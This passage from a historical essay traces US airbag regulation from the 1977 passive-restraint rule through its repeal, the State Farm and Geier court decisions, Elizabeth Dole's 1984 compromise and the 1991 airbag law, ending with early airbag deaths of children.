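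NHTSA published the next major rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection*, in July 1984. Its table of contents has well over a hundred headings, including ones on product liability, the propellant sodium azide and one supplier's design, but none on children. The rule did mention the danger to children in small cars, and the Supreme Court cited those passages in *Geier v. American Honda* in 2000. But the rule's main casualty tables group people by where they sat, not by age.

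The summary of NHTSA's accompanying impact analysis likewise has no separate figure for children. With airbags for the driver and the right front passenger in every car, and belt use as low as it then was, the agency forecast 4,340 to 8,810 fewer deaths a year. With airbags for drivers only, it forecast 3,200 to 6,520. So about three-quarters of the expected benefit came from the driver's airbag, while nearly all the danger to children came from the passenger's. Regulators could have required driver airbags and held back the passenger requirement until carmakers had shown that passenger airbags were safe for children. By the agency's own figures, though, holding it back would have meant between 1,100 and 2,300 more deaths a year than having both airbags in every car.

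### Warnings from an interested party

Regulators knew about the danger to children, since General Motors had described it at their own meeting in 1969. They did not entirely ignore it, because they answered Ford in 1971 and, if Nader is correct, later went through the companies' data. Their mistake was to treat a promising design as a finished solution, and then to issue rules that a harsher bag could also satisfy.

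Officials may instead have heard the warning and discounted it because it came from companies that had fought the rule from the start. The journalist Brown (1997) blamed both reporters and carmakers for this. Reporters were reluctant to question the airbag because they did not want to be associated with the carmakers, and the carmakers "did a fairly lousy job" of explaining its dangers, often sounding more worried about production costs than about lives.

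A regulator can reasonably discount a company's warning that airbags are dangerous if the company wants to avoid installing them and would give the warning whether or not it was true. The regulator learns something from the warning only if the company would be less likely to give it when it is false.

By the late 1970s, carmakers had given people reasons to distrust them. In 1977 a General Motors official told Congress that the company's airbags with lap belts were only about 10 percent effective against significant injuries. Haddon replied that the company had taken most of a year to hand over the data, and that General Motors' own matched cases showed 44 percent fewer serious injuries to the head, face, neck and torso. Nader's *The Air Bag Dust* records that General Motors quoted a price of $193 in 1977 and about $600 by 1980, when a parts manufacturer thought $250 would leave a good profit.

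Some airbag supporters came to see a motive behind any bad result. In 1977, Representative John Dingell brought up crash tests in which two cadavers with airbags had broken ribs. Haddon had sensible medical objections, including that heart massage around the time of death might have broken one cadaver's ribs. But he also dismissed the matter as "one more attempt to raise a technological red herring" by people who opposed regulation on principle, even though a laboratory had run the tests for NHTSA itself.

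The discounting explanation is less convincing for the early warnings. When General Motors described the lethal blow to the child dummy, it also told regulators that passive restraints offered the greatest promise for protecting people, and in 1970 it proposed making airbags standard. Patrick, who ran the baboon experiments, had predicted in 1969 that people would one day find the opposition to airbags hard to believe. Ford's dashboard label could only make its own product harder to sell, although the company's lawyers may have wanted it. The General Accounting Office had no commercial interest in the outcome. These sources had little reason to invent a danger to children, and officials should have given them more weight than Ford's advertisements.

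The companies also stopped pressing their concern about children, which made the danger look less serious. In June 1980 General Motors abandoned its plan to put airbags in large 1982 cars. According to Nader's *Is GM Full of Hot Air?*, a company spokesman blamed the cost of tooling, not the danger to children. Nader had written earlier that year that the company had solved the "remaining minor technical problems". Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA under President Carter, praised the "superb and reliable performance" of airbags in a 1984 book.

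Carmakers raised the objection again later in the 1980s, when Ford was willing to install airbags for drivers but wanted more time for passengers. They said they still had work to do on the problem of children or adults who were out of position. Nader called this an excuse. He thought they wanted to charge for airbags in two installments, and pointed out that the department had settled the question a decade before. The carmakers' warning was true this time, though it also served their interests.

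General Motors had been testing airbags with dummies representing three-year-olds since 1972, and NHTSA could have required every carmaker to do the same and publish the measurements. Nobody knew exactly what a child could survive, so any pass mark would have been rough, but it would still have separated the gentler airbags from the most violent.

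## The 1977 mandate, its repeal and the Supreme Court, 1977 to 1983

Brock Adams succeeded Coleman as Secretary of Transportation in January 1977, reopened the question of a mandate in March, and issued a rule on June 30 that let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts. Large cars had to comply first. According to the Department of Transportation's *Motor vehicle occupant crash protection* (1977), the deadline was September 1, 1981 for new cars with a wheelbase (the distance between the axles) over 114 inches, September 1, 1982 for those over 100 inches, and September 1, 1983 for all the rest. The rule did not include a test with a child dummy.

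Adams accepted most of Coleman's findings, including that passive restraints would work and that buyers could afford them. His department put the extra cost at $112 a car for airbags and $25 for automatic belts. But he did not share Coleman's fear that people would rebel as they had against the ignition interlock. Adams thought they had hated the interlock because it made them do something before they could drive. Since passive restraints would not do this, he saw no need for Coleman's voluntary trial.

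The wait was long partly because suppliers would have to produce about ten times as much sodium azide, and engineers would have to redesign the instrument panels of small cars and perhaps their engine compartments. But NHTSA had recommended that every car comply by September 1980, and under the phase-in, people in small cars, which protect their occupants least, would wait longest. Congress could have rejected the rule, but the Senate voted 65 to 31 to set aside a motion to do so, and the House never voted.

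### Challenges from both sides

Opponents and supporters of airbags both sued. The Pacific Legal Foundation argued that the evidence for airbags was too thin and that Adams had ignored their dangers and the public's likely reaction. Ralph Nader argued that Adams had no right to delay so long. Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright (1979) rejected both challenges in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

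The department had run more than 2,000 crash tests of airbags, 188 of them with human volunteers. On the road, deaths in airbag cars exceeded the agency's estimates, but Wright thought that about 200 crashes were too few to overturn those estimates. He also noted that there had been 29 injuries, against an expected 60. He deferred to the agency, but said that regulators who base a standard on simulated crashes must watch closely what happens on the road and change the standard where necessary.

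Adams had written that the law did not require him to consider public acceptance. Wright disagreed. A standard has to be "practicable", and Wright thought a safety system was hardly practicable if it annoyed motorists so much that they disabled it. Adams won anyway because he had in fact explained why he expected little resistance. His explanation had some support, since people were using about 80 percent of the automatic belts in the 65,000 cars that had them. Regulators now had to consider public reaction, though two Secretaries could reasonably predict different reactions from the same evidence.

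Wright said much less about the danger to children. He acknowledged that a rapidly inflating bag might injure people who were out of position, "especially children", but answered that new methods of generating gas allowed bags to start inflating more slowly. Like NHTSA officials in 1971, he relied on a gentler design that the rule did not require.

### A belt that people could unhook

The department had expected most carmakers to choose airbags. Automatic belts hung from the door and suited only cars with bucket seats, which the department thought made up about a quarter of American cars. For planning, NHTSA assumed that 60 percent of new cars would have airbags and 40 percent automatic belts. By 1981 carmakers were planning automatic belts for about 99 percent of new cars, and most of these belts could be detached at a buckle.

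Regulators had allowed the buckle more or less by accident. In 1971 NHTSA proposed that automatic belts have an emergency release, so that people could get out after a crash, but one that did not separate the belt. In April 1974 it accepted a carmaker's suggestion of an ordinary latch, on condition that an interlock and a buzzer discouraged people from leaving the belt undone. Six months later Congress banned the interlock and the continuous buzzer. NHTSA then dropped the condition but still allowed the latch, so carmakers could comply with an automatic belt that owners could unhook and leave undone permanently.

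In 1978 General Motors asked for permission to use a better design, a continuous belt that pays out slack from a spool in an emergency but does not detach. The company argued that regulators should worry more about people disabling the belts now that every car would need passive protection. NHTSA agreed to allow the continuous belt but still permitted the detachable one.

Congress came close to changing the rule. In December 1979 the House voted 320 to 73 for an amendment by Representative David Stockman that would have let buyers choose ordinary belts. A House and Senate conference replaced it with a compromise that would have required the five largest sellers of cars to offer airbags on at least one car line. In October 1980 the House voted 209 to 192 for the compromise, short of the two-thirds required under the procedure its sponsors had chosen. Adams's rule, including its latch provision,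 was therefore still in place when Ronald Reagan became president.

### The argument for repeal

Reagan's Secretary of Transportation, Andrew Lewis, reopened the rule in February 1981, about a month after taking office. He cited high unemployment, poor car sales and the carmakers' losses. In April the department postponed the first deadline by a year, and the White House announced the delay as part of a package to help the car industry. On October 29, NHTSA repealed the requirement for passive restraints.

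The repeal notice did not dispute that airbags worked. Its argument, which the D.C. Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (1982) quotes at length, began with carmakers' plans. NHTSA was "reasonably certain" that the overwhelming majority of new cars would have detachable automatic belts. The evidence was incomplete. Of the sixteen carmakers that took part, only five described their own plans this way, five more made predictions about the industry, and six did not address the question. But nobody identified a carmaker that planned to fit airbags widely.

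NHTSA reasoned that an automatic belt, once detached, is the same as an ordinary belt, and only 11 percent of Americans wore ordinary belts by then. The agency granted that automatic belts might raise this figure somewhat but wrote that it could not reliably predict an increase of even five percentage points.

There was evidence that pointed the other way. NHTSA had figures for two small cars that buyers could get with either kind of belt:

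| Car | Use of ordinary belts | Use of automatic belts | Interlock on the automatic belt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volkswagen Rabbit, 1975 to 1980 | 34% | 84% | Yes |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1978 and 1979 | 34% | 72% | Yes |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1980 | 31% | 70% | No |

NHTSA discounted these results because interlocks had discouraged people from detaching the belts, and because the buyers were unusual. Belt use barely fell when General Motors removed the interlock from the 1980 Chevettes, which weakens the first objection. The second is stronger, because about a third of these buyers wore ordinary belts, three times the national rate, and people who choose an automatic belt may be less inclined to detach it than people who get one without choosing it.

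Finally, NHTSA weighed the cost of passive restraints, which would add an average of $89 to the price and running costs of a car, or about $1 billion a year nationwide. The agency calculated that belt use would have to rise by 13 percentage points, from 11 to 24 percent, to justify this. Since it could not predict a rise of even five points, it concluded that the cost was unreasonable and the requirement impracticable. It also feared that an expensive rule with little effect would turn people against safety regulation.

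NHTSA estimated that raising belt use from 11 to 60 percent would save 8,750 lives a year, or about 180 per percentage point. If the relationship is roughly linear, the break-even increase would save about 2,300 lives a year, and the five-point increase that the agency declined to predict would save about 900.

Even if every step of this reasoning was right, it was an argument only against detachable belts. NHTSA dismissed continuous belts briefly, grouping them with interlocks as "use-compelling" features and warning that people had an irrational fear of being trapped after a crash. It did not discuss requiring airbags in every car. In its impact analysis, the agency set airbags aside because carmakers had decided not to use them, although it estimated that they would cost $200 to $330 each if every car had them, compared with as much as $1,200 if a company made only 10,000.

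### The insurers win an appeal

State Farm, a large car insurer, and a trade association of insurers challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit. The American Academy of Pediatrics joined a brief on their side, which suggests how little the danger of airbags to children figured in the debate by then.

Judge Abner Mikva ruled for the insurers in 1982. NHTSA had found "substantial uncertainty" about belt use and treated this as a reason to repeal. Mikva thought that because the agency had once found that the rule would save lives efficiently, it now needed some evidence or logical argument that the rule would not. He saw "not one iota" of evidence that belt use would rise by less than 13 points. If the existing figures were unreliable, NHTSA could have surveyed drivers or tested prototypes. He thought it would be just as unreasonable to adopt a new rule merely because nobody could be sure that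 the status quo was better.

He also objected that NHTSA had let carmakers' plans define its options. Adams's rule was a performance standard, so a device that did not perform should not have satisfied it. If detachable belts were no better than ordinary ones, the obvious response was for NHTSA to stop accepting them.

Mikva reviewed the repeal more strictly than usual because he read the votes in Congress between 1974 and 1980 as a commitment to automatic protection. That reading was the weakest part of the opinion, because Congress had passed none of the relevant bills in 1980 and the House had voted overwhelmingly for Stockman's amendment a year before.

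A favorable judgment could not quickly put passive restraints into cars, because carmakers had begun to dismantle their programs within hours of the repeal. The Christian Science Monitor's *It's seat belts or air bags, court tells US carmakers* (1982) reported that in August the court required automatic belts or airbags in cars built after September 1, 1983. The companies doubted that they could meet the date, and in October NHTSA told the judges that compliance was not practicable before September 1985. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in November.

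### What all nine justices agreed on

The carmakers' association argued that courts should judge a repeal as leniently as a decision not to regulate in the first place. Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, rejected this for a unanimous Court. The 1966 Act provides for judicial review of orders "establishing, amending, or revoking" a standard, without distinguishing between them. A repeal also reverses the agency's own earlier judgment about how best to carry out the law, so the agency has to explain what changed. White added that changing circumstances may equally call for repealing a rule, revising it or making it stricter.

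The Court asked whether the repeal was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act. White described this review as narrow and said judges may not replace the agency's policy with their own. But the agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. It normally fails the test if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to be put down to expertise or a difference of opinion. White refused to apply the stricter review that Mikva had drawn from later votes in Congress.

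NHTSA failed this test on airbags. White found "not one sentence" about an airbag-only rule in the agency's statement, although Adams's standard had allowed airbags and the agency still considered them effective. The faults of detachable belts justified only removing those belts from the list of acceptable devices. The industry's preference for belts did not matter either. The Court said carmakers had fought "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag for nearly a decade and lost. An agency could not abandon a standard just because the companies then chose a device that did not work.

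Government and industry lawyers offered reasons against requiring airbags, including the difficulty of fitting them in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. White would not consider these reasons because NHTSA had not given them when it repealed the rule, and a court can uphold an agency's decision only on grounds the agency itself stated.

### Five to four on uncertainty

The justices divided over detachable belts. The carmakers argued that substantial uncertainty about whether a rule will work is enough on its own to justify repealing it. White agreed in part, writing that an agency may decline to adopt a standard because it doubts the benefits, and may revoke one because of "serious uncertainties" if the record supports them and the agency explains itself. The lack of direct evidence for NHTSA's prediction did not by itself make the repeal unlawful. White wrote that the available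 data often do not settle a question, and that officials must then use judgment to get from facts and probabilities to a policy.

However, an agency cannot "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'" as its justification. It must discuss the available evidence and show how that evidence leads to its choice. Generally, it should also explain why it is repealing the rule before looking for more evidence.

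White's ruling was more lenient than Mikva's, which required evidence that the rule would fail. White wanted the agency to explain why repeal was the sensible response, given what was and was not known. An agency with poor data could do that by reasoning carefully about what it had, but under Mikva's approach it might have had to keep or suspend the rule until better data arrived.

White concluded that NHTSA had overlooked the main difference between the two kinds of belt. People have to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, while a detachable automatic belt works by itself until someone unhooks it, and does so again once reattached. Inertia therefore favors use of the automatic belt. Surveys for the agency had found that most people who did not wear belts forgot them or found them bothersome, while 20 to 40 percent of the public opposed wearing them. If only the opponents unhooked their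 automatic belts, at least 60 percent of people would be wearing them, far above the 24 percent that would justify the cost. Some people who merely found belts bothersome would surely unhook them too, but NHTSA had not discussed these surveys when it explained its decision.

Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justices Lewis Powell and Sandra Day O'Connor, thought NHTSA's explanation of its decision on detachable belts was adequate, though "by no means a model." In his view, the agency had acknowledged that belt use would probably rise a little, judged that the increase would not be worth the cost, and given reasonable grounds for distrusting the figures from Rabbits and Chevettes. Rehnquist agreed that NHTSA should have explained why it did not keep airbags and continuous belts as options. White had pointed out that continuous belts, unlike interlocks, do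 not stop anyone from starting a car, so NHTSA needed to justify comparing the two and had not done so.

Rehnquist's objection to the majority's method had some merit. White said that the agency should judge the reliability of the field studies, then offered his own theory about inertia. But he required NHTSA only to address an obvious consideration that its own surveys supported, not to accept his theory. That was a modest demand of an agency withdrawing a rule it had once expected to save thousands of lives a year.

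Rehnquist also wrote that the agency's change of mind seemed to be related to the election of a president from another party, which the other opinions had mostly not discussed. He saw nothing wrong with this. Officials in one administration may give more weight to public resistance and uncertainty than their predecessors did, and he called an election "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reassessing costs and benefits. But a new administration may not, in his view, ignore the standards Congress has set or refuse to enforce laws it dislikes. The majority did not reject this view. White quoted an earlier ruling that an agency's idea of the public interest may change "with or without a change in circumstances", so long as the agency supplies a reasoned analysis.

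### The limits of the ruling

The Court left open whether cars should have airbags, and Rehnquist noted that NHTSA could still repeal the whole standard if it gave a rational explanation. White wrote that an agency need not consider every conceivable alternative, but NHTSA had to consider airbags because they were already an approved way to comply with the existing rule and the agency had itself found them effective and worth their cost. The ruling also does not force an agency to act where it has never acted. An official who declines to impose a requirement, as Coleman did, may owe a less thorough explanation than one who withdraws a requirement.

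Good reasoning in this sense also depends on which issues people raise. White started from the 1977 finding that airbags were effective and did not discuss children. A regulator could have answered every question the justices asked and still required an airbag that was dangerous to a child close to it.

Later justices applied the ruling well beyond cars. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), a majority relied on it to overturn the first Trump administration's decision to end a program that protected some young immigrants from deportation. Officials had objected mainly to the benefits that came with the program and had not considered keeping the protection from deportation without them, much as regulators had objected to detachable belts without considering a requirement for airbags alone. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025),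 the Court unanimously rejected a related complaint from e-cigarette companies, which said the Food and Drug Administration had changed its position on the scientific evidence they needed. The justices found the agency's decisions sufficiently consistent with its earlier guidance. Because the case concerned refusals to approve products, the Court did not address how much evidence an agency needs before it repeals a safety rule.

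White sent the airbag case back to NHTSA without restoring the September 1983 deadline. He wrote that the agency had good enough reason to suspend the standard while it reconsidered, but not to repeal it. The department suspended the requirement for another year and began a new rulemaking.

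## The 1984 compromise and the 1991 airbag law

Elizabeth Dole, who had become Secretary of Transportation in February 1983, had to make the new decision. That October her department put forward options that ranged from requiring airbags in every car to repealing the standard again. It asked the public 91 questions, held hearings in Los Angeles, Kansas City and Washington, and received more than 7,800 comments. The Supreme Court had left Dole free to choose almost any of the options, as long as she explained how the evidence supported her choice. But nobody yet knew how well airbags prevented deaths, or how many people would leave an automatic belt attached.

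### Forecasts for 1990

In July 1984 NHTSA published forecasts of what each option would achieve once every car complied. The effectiveness figures compare a person using the device with a person using nothing. The lives saved are in addition to those that belts were already saving at the 12.5 percent usage rate of the time.

| Option | Effectiveness against death | Lives saved a year | Lifetime cost per car |
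| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airbags, nobody wears a belt | 20–40% | 3,780–8,630 | $364 |
| Airbags, 12.5% also wear a lap belt | 40–50% with the belt | 4,410–8,960 | $364 |
| Airbags, 12.5% also wear lap and shoulder belts | 45–55% with the belts | 4,570–9,110 | $364 |
| Automatic belts, 20% use | 35–50% | 520–980 | $51 |
| Automatic belts, 70% use | 35–50% | 5,030–7,510 | $51 |
| Belt laws in every state, 40% to 70% use | 40–50% | 2,830–7,510 | Almost none |

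To estimate how many drivers' lives airbags would save, the analysts first projected that 18,050 drivers would die in 1990 if 14 percent wore belts that were 45 percent effective. Without any belts, 18,050 ÷ (1 − 0.14 × 0.45), or about 19,260, would die. Airbags that were 30 percent effective, and in working order in 98 percent of cars, would prevent about 5,660 of those deaths. The analysts then subtracted the 1,210 drivers whom belts were already saving, which left 4,450 additional lives saved. The forecast for airbags alone therefore assumes that everyone who wore a belt would stop, which was probably too pessimistic.

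The effectiveness range was wide because so few airbag cars had crashed. It may also have been too high. Later crash data showed that an airbag alone cut deaths in frontal crashes by 34 percent, and about 55 percent of deaths and injuries occurred in such crashes. If airbags did nothing in other crashes, they cut deaths by about 19 percent overall, just below the bottom of the 1984 range.

### How many people would stay buckled

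The range for automatic belts depended mostly on whether people would use them, and the evidence on that conflicted. Observers found 80 percent of the automatic belts in Volkswagen Rabbits in use, but police reports of Rabbit crashes put the figure at 53 percent. Most of these cars also had an ignition interlock, which the department could no longer require.

General Motors had tried to isolate the interlock's effect by fitting 90 rental Chevettes at a Florida airport with different belts and electronic monitors, which recorded belt use over 67,610 starts. Drivers used an automatic belt 74 percent of the time with an interlock and 23 percent without one. They used ordinary belts with the standard warning 13 percent of the time. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, objected that the company had not published its methods, that the renters may have known they were being studied, and that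 the rental agency may not have reattached every belt between customers. The company replied that the agency had agreed to reattach them, but did not document the rest. The study was weak evidence for any exact figure, but it gave good reason not to expect 80 percent use in ordinary cars.

NHTSA could also get very different forecasts from the same data. Across all its Rabbit and Chevette data, people used automatic belts 64 percent of the time and ordinary belts 23 percent. Adding the 41-point difference to the national rate for drivers, 14 percent, gave a forecast of 55 percent. Multiplying 14 percent by the ratio of automatic to ordinary belt use gave 39 percent. The data didn't show which method was right.

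Outside opinion was just as divided. General Motors and Ford expected belt use to fall back to the level of ordinary belts once people unhooked the automatic ones. Nordhaus expected a gain of 33 percentage points. John Graham of Harvard surveyed seven experts, who predicted a gain of 10 points for detachable belts, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lay between 5 and 40. The agency finally used a range of 20 to 70 percent and did not estimate which part was most likely.

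### Why the break-even point is 44 percent

To compare the devices, the analysts calculated what percentage of people would have to use automatic belts for the belts to save as many lives as airbags. In one example, the belts are 50 percent effective and the airbags 20 percent effective. Dividing 20 by 50 suggests a break-even point of 40 percent use, but NHTSA reported 44 percent.

The difference comes from two assumptions. The analysts assumed that 12.5 percent of people in airbag cars would wear a lap belt, which would raise their protection from 20 to 40 percent. They also assumed that 2 percent of airbags would not work, mainly because owners had removed them or had not replaced them after a crash. The calculation is 0.98 × (0.875 × 20 + 0.125 × 40) ÷ 50, or about 44 percent. If nobody in the airbag cars wears a lap belt, the result falls to 39 percent.

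This example uses the high effectiveness estimate for belts and the low one for airbags. Even so, automatic belts would have needed about three times the usage rate of ordinary belts to match airbags. The break-even usage rate was 63 percent with the low estimates for both devices and 81 percent with the high estimates. With the high estimate for airbags and the low one for belts, automatic belts would have saved fewer lives than airbags even if everyone used them.

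The break-even points for lives saved don't account for cost. The department's 1981 figures imply sales of about 11 million new cars a year. At that volume, airbags would cost roughly $450,000 to $900,000 for each life saved, before counting injuries prevented or lower insurance premiums. Automatic belts would cost about $570,000 to $1.1 million per life at 20 percent use, but only $75,000 to $110,000 at 70 percent. Whether belts were far better value than airbags or no better depended on a usage rate that nobody could predict, which was a good reason to try both devices before requiring either.

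### Dole's rule

Dole signed the rule on July 11, 1984. It required automatic protection for the driver and the right front passenger, but carmakers could still choose airbags or automatic belts, including detachable ones. Each company had to comply in 10 percent of the cars it built from September 1986, 25 percent from September 1987, 40 percent from September 1988, and all of them from September 1989.

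During the first three years, a car that protected its driver by some means other than an automatic belt counted as one and a half cars. A company that chose airbags could meet the 10 percent quota by putting them in 6.67 percent of its cars. The credit reduced the number of people with automatic protection in the short run but provided experience with airbags.

The most disputed provision, which opponents called the "trap door", would have cancelled the whole requirement if states with two-thirds of the US population passed suitable seat belt laws by April 1, 1989. A law counted only if it set a fine of at least $25, excused people only for medical reasons, and allowed courts to reduce the damages awarded to an injured person who had not worn a belt. The state also had to encourage compliance and evaluate the results.

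According to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years*, Dole offered the cancellation to placate opponents. She later said that linking airbags to belt laws had made sense when only 13 percent of Americans wore belts. Belt laws also had the advantage of applying to every car on the road at once, while a rule for new cars takes effect only as people replace old ones. NHTSA estimated that ten years after such a rule, about a quarter of deaths would still occur in cars without automatic restraints. If every state passed a law immediately and belt use reached 70 percent, the laws would save about 67,000 lives in the first decade, compared with 28,000 for airbags.

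However, the trap door required laws covering only two-thirds of the population. The department estimated that these laws would save 2,160 to 4,500 lives a year, while airbags would save fewer at first but more than 6,000 a year by the fourteenth year. Cancelling the rule would therefore have sacrificed a larger long-term benefit for a quicker one, when the country could have had both. By the same estimates, airbags and belt laws together would save 38,000 to 49,000 lives in ten years, even if most states took five or six years to pass their laws.

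### Why Dole did not require airbags

The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, filed in 1987 to defend the rule, gives four reasons for not requiring airbags in every car. Airbags were expensive. The public worried that they might go off by accident, fail in a crash, or expose people to sodium azide. Requiring one device might discourage companies from developing better ones. Airbags also had technical problems, especially in small cars and with people who were out of position, "particularly small children".

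In its own analysis, the department was less worried about children. At the Kansas City hearing in December 1983, Roger Maugh of Ford had explained that an airbag designed to stop two large people across the front seat needed "a tremendous amount of energy", and that this energy endangered anyone out of position. NHTSA quoted Maugh's testimony and replied that it did not believe the problem was large. Officials thus counted the danger against a mandate, but did not think it justified a test with a child dummy for the airbags that carmakers chose to install.

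### State Farm v. Dole

Insurers and the state of New York challenged the rule. In the D.C. Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Dole* (1986), Judge Kenneth Starr refused to decide whether the clause canceling the rule if enough states passed seat belt laws was lawful, because it would probably never take effect. By then twenty states with 60 percent of the population had belt laws, but apparently none met all of Dole's conditions. Anyone who objected to the clause could return to court if cancellation became likely.

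The insurers said that states were deliberately writing belt laws that would not count toward cancelling the federal rule. New Jersey, for example, had chosen a fine of $20 for this reason. Other states provided that their belt laws would lapse if the Secretary counted them. The insurers wanted both strict belt laws and automatic protection, but under the rule, success with either put the other at risk. Starr thought this hardship was too speculative to justify a ruling, particularly since New Jersey was not a party to the case.

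He did rule on New York's argument that Dole should have required airbags, non-detachable belts, or both, and rejected it. Dole had considered the cost of airbags and the public's likely reaction, as the law allowed. She had also cited surveys in which 10 to 20 percent of people said they would be likely to cut a belt that did not detach, which would leave both them and later owners of the car without a working belt.

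Judge Abner Mikva, who had written the 1982 opinion against the repeal, dissented on these points. He noted that the department had objected to the $800 cost of replacing an airbag because many owners would not pay it, yet its own forecasts assumed that 98 percent of cars would have a working airbag. He objected that Dole had never properly explained why the country should not have both belt laws and automatic restraints. He also doubted that she could use a vehicle standard to influence state laws on how people behave, since the 1966 Act covered only vehicles and their equipment.

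Mikva was right that the department's own figures favored having both. But Starr correctly predicted that the trap door would not open, and the requirement took full effect in September 1989.

### Belt laws and driver airbags

Only New York had a belt law when Dole signed the rule. By March 1987, according to the Department of Justice, at least 23 more states and the District of Columbia had passed one, and the laws covered about 70 percent of the population. Under these laws, belt use ranged from 23 percent in Kansas to 75 percent in North Carolina. In the 19 cities where NHTSA's observers recorded belt use, it rose from 14 percent in 1984 to 51 percent in 1991. Douglas Toms had not expected any legislature to pass such a law in the early 1970s. The D.C. Circuit thought the states had acted in response to the federal rule. The trap door seems to have helped produce these laws, although it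 also gave states a reason to weaken them.

Higher belt use made airbags less valuable. The midpoints of the 1984 effectiveness estimates were 30 percent for an airbag alone, 45 percent for a belt alone and 50 percent for both. At 12.5 percent belt use, adding airbags prevents about 27 of every 100 deaths that would occur without any restraints. At 51 percent use, it prevents about 17. The real decline was probably smaller, because unbelted people tended to have more serious crashes, as the IIHS had told the department in 1984.

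Airbags nevertheless began to sell. In 1984 Mercedes-Benz was the only company offering them to the American public, and the federal government had ordered 5,000 Fords with driver airbags for its own use. At least eight 1987 models had a driver airbag. In 1987 NHTSA allowed companies that installed a driver airbag to keep an ordinary belt for the passenger until September 1993, which made the driver airbag a much easier way to comply. Chrysler, under Lee Iacocca, began making driver airbags standard in 1988 and had them in all its American-built cars by the 1990 model year. Iacocca, who had gone to the White House in 1971 to ask for relief from safety rules, now promoted the airbag in advertisements.

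In December 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act, a large transport law that specifically required airbags. Every car built from September 1997 had to have one for the driver and one for the right front passenger, along with ordinary lap and shoulder belts. Light trucks had to comply a year later. Owner's manuals had to explain that the airbag supplemented the belts and did not replace them, but the law did not require a warning about children.

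The 1991 law ended the choice of devices that regulators had preserved since 1969. NHTSA could still change how it tested passenger airbags, but it could no longer let companies leave them out.

### Regulation or demand

People dispute whether the rule or the market deserves credit for the airbag's success. The case for the market is that, as NHTSA later noted, no regulation of the 1970s or 1980s specifically required an airbag. Carmakers could comply with automatic belts at a lifetime cost of $51 a car, while a driver's airbag cost $232. The extra credit for airbags did not close this gap. In the third year, a company that built a million cars could comply by putting automatic belts in 400,000 of them for about $20 million, or driver airbags in 267,000 for about $62 million. A company that chose airbags must have expected buyers to value them.

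The case for regulation starts in 1976, when General Motors gave up on airbags. No company offered them to the American public again until the 1984 model year. After 1986, Dole's rule often meant that a company that left the airbag out of a car had to install an automatic belt instead. Many people disliked automatic belts. In surveys that NHTSA cited, 49 percent of owners of Chevettes with automatic belts said they would prefer ordinary belts in their next car, and 22 percent of owners of the 1980 version had removed or disabled the automatic belt. A driver's airbag let a company comply and keep the belts that buyers were used to.

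The best explanation is that the rule forced carmakers to offer some kind of automatic restraint, and buyers influenced which kind. Demand alone had not brought airbags back after 1976, but without it carmakers could have met the rule with cheap automatic belts, as they had planned to do in 1981. Demand explains little about the spread of passenger airbags, because the market started with driver airbags and Congress required both before most buyers had chosen either.

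### The lawsuit over a 1987 Honda

Dole's decision to let carmakers use a mix of devices still mattered years after Congress ended that choice. In 1992 Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and was seriously injured. She was wearing her belts, and the car had no airbag. She and her parents sued Honda under District of Columbia law, arguing that it had been negligent in designing the car without one. Honda had complied with Standard 208, which in the 1987 model year required automatic protection in only a tenth of its cars.

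The Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000). The 1966 Act barred states from setting a safety standard that differed from the federal one, but it provided that complying with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, read the two provisions together and found that the Act did not block every lawsuit of this kind. A suit over brakes, for instance, could proceed if the federal standard set only a minimum. But a state could not impose a duty that would defeat the purpose of a federal rule.

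The case therefore depended on the purpose of Dole's rule. Geier and the four dissenters regarded it as a minimum, so installing more airbags sooner would only advance the rule's aims. Breyer thought the department had deliberately sought a variety of devices and a gradual start in order to gather data comparing them, give companies time to lower costs and solve safety problems, and avoid another public backlash like the one over the ignition interlock. A jury verdict that every such Honda needed an airbag would have imposed the immediate, single-device mandate that Dole had rejected. According to the Supreme Court, it would also have made state belt laws less likely, because the trap door could not have spared carmakers from installing airbags.

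Courts in at least five states had allowed such suits, and sixteen states asked the justices to do the same. Breyer's account of the rule's purpose fits the 1984 record well, since Dole had considered requiring airbags and explained why she did not. His argument that this purpose blocked the suit is weaker, because Dole's department had not said in the rule that it would bar such suits, and the majority gave some weight to the government's later statement that they would interfere with its aims. The ruling let a carmaker defend itself by citing the flexibility regulators had allowed it, even when the person suing might have been protected by an airbag.

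## How airbags killed children and small adults, and how the harm was measured

The number of vehicles with a passenger airbag rose from about 1.4 million in the 1993 model year to 10.8 million in the 1996 model year. According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, the agency confirmed the first death from a frontal airbag in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. By mid-November 1996 it had attributed 51 deaths to airbags, all in crashes mild enough to survive.

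### Infants, unbelted children and short drivers

On September 20, 1995, a 26-year-old woman drove a Toyota Camry through a red light and hit another car. The passenger airbag struck the back of a rear-facing infant seat beside her and broke it in several places, and the five-month-old in it died of skull injuries. The driver was bruised, and a three-year-old in the back was unhurt. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, describes the crash in its *Safety Recommendation* (1996) and notes that labels on both sides of the infant seat warned against using it in front of an airbag.

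Winston and Reed, in *Air Bags and Children*, reviewed 29 crashes between April 1993 and August 1996 in which an airbag killed or critically injured a child. Eleven of the children were infants aged one week to nine months in rear-facing seats, and seven of them died. The opening airbag or its cover crushed the seat against the baby's head.

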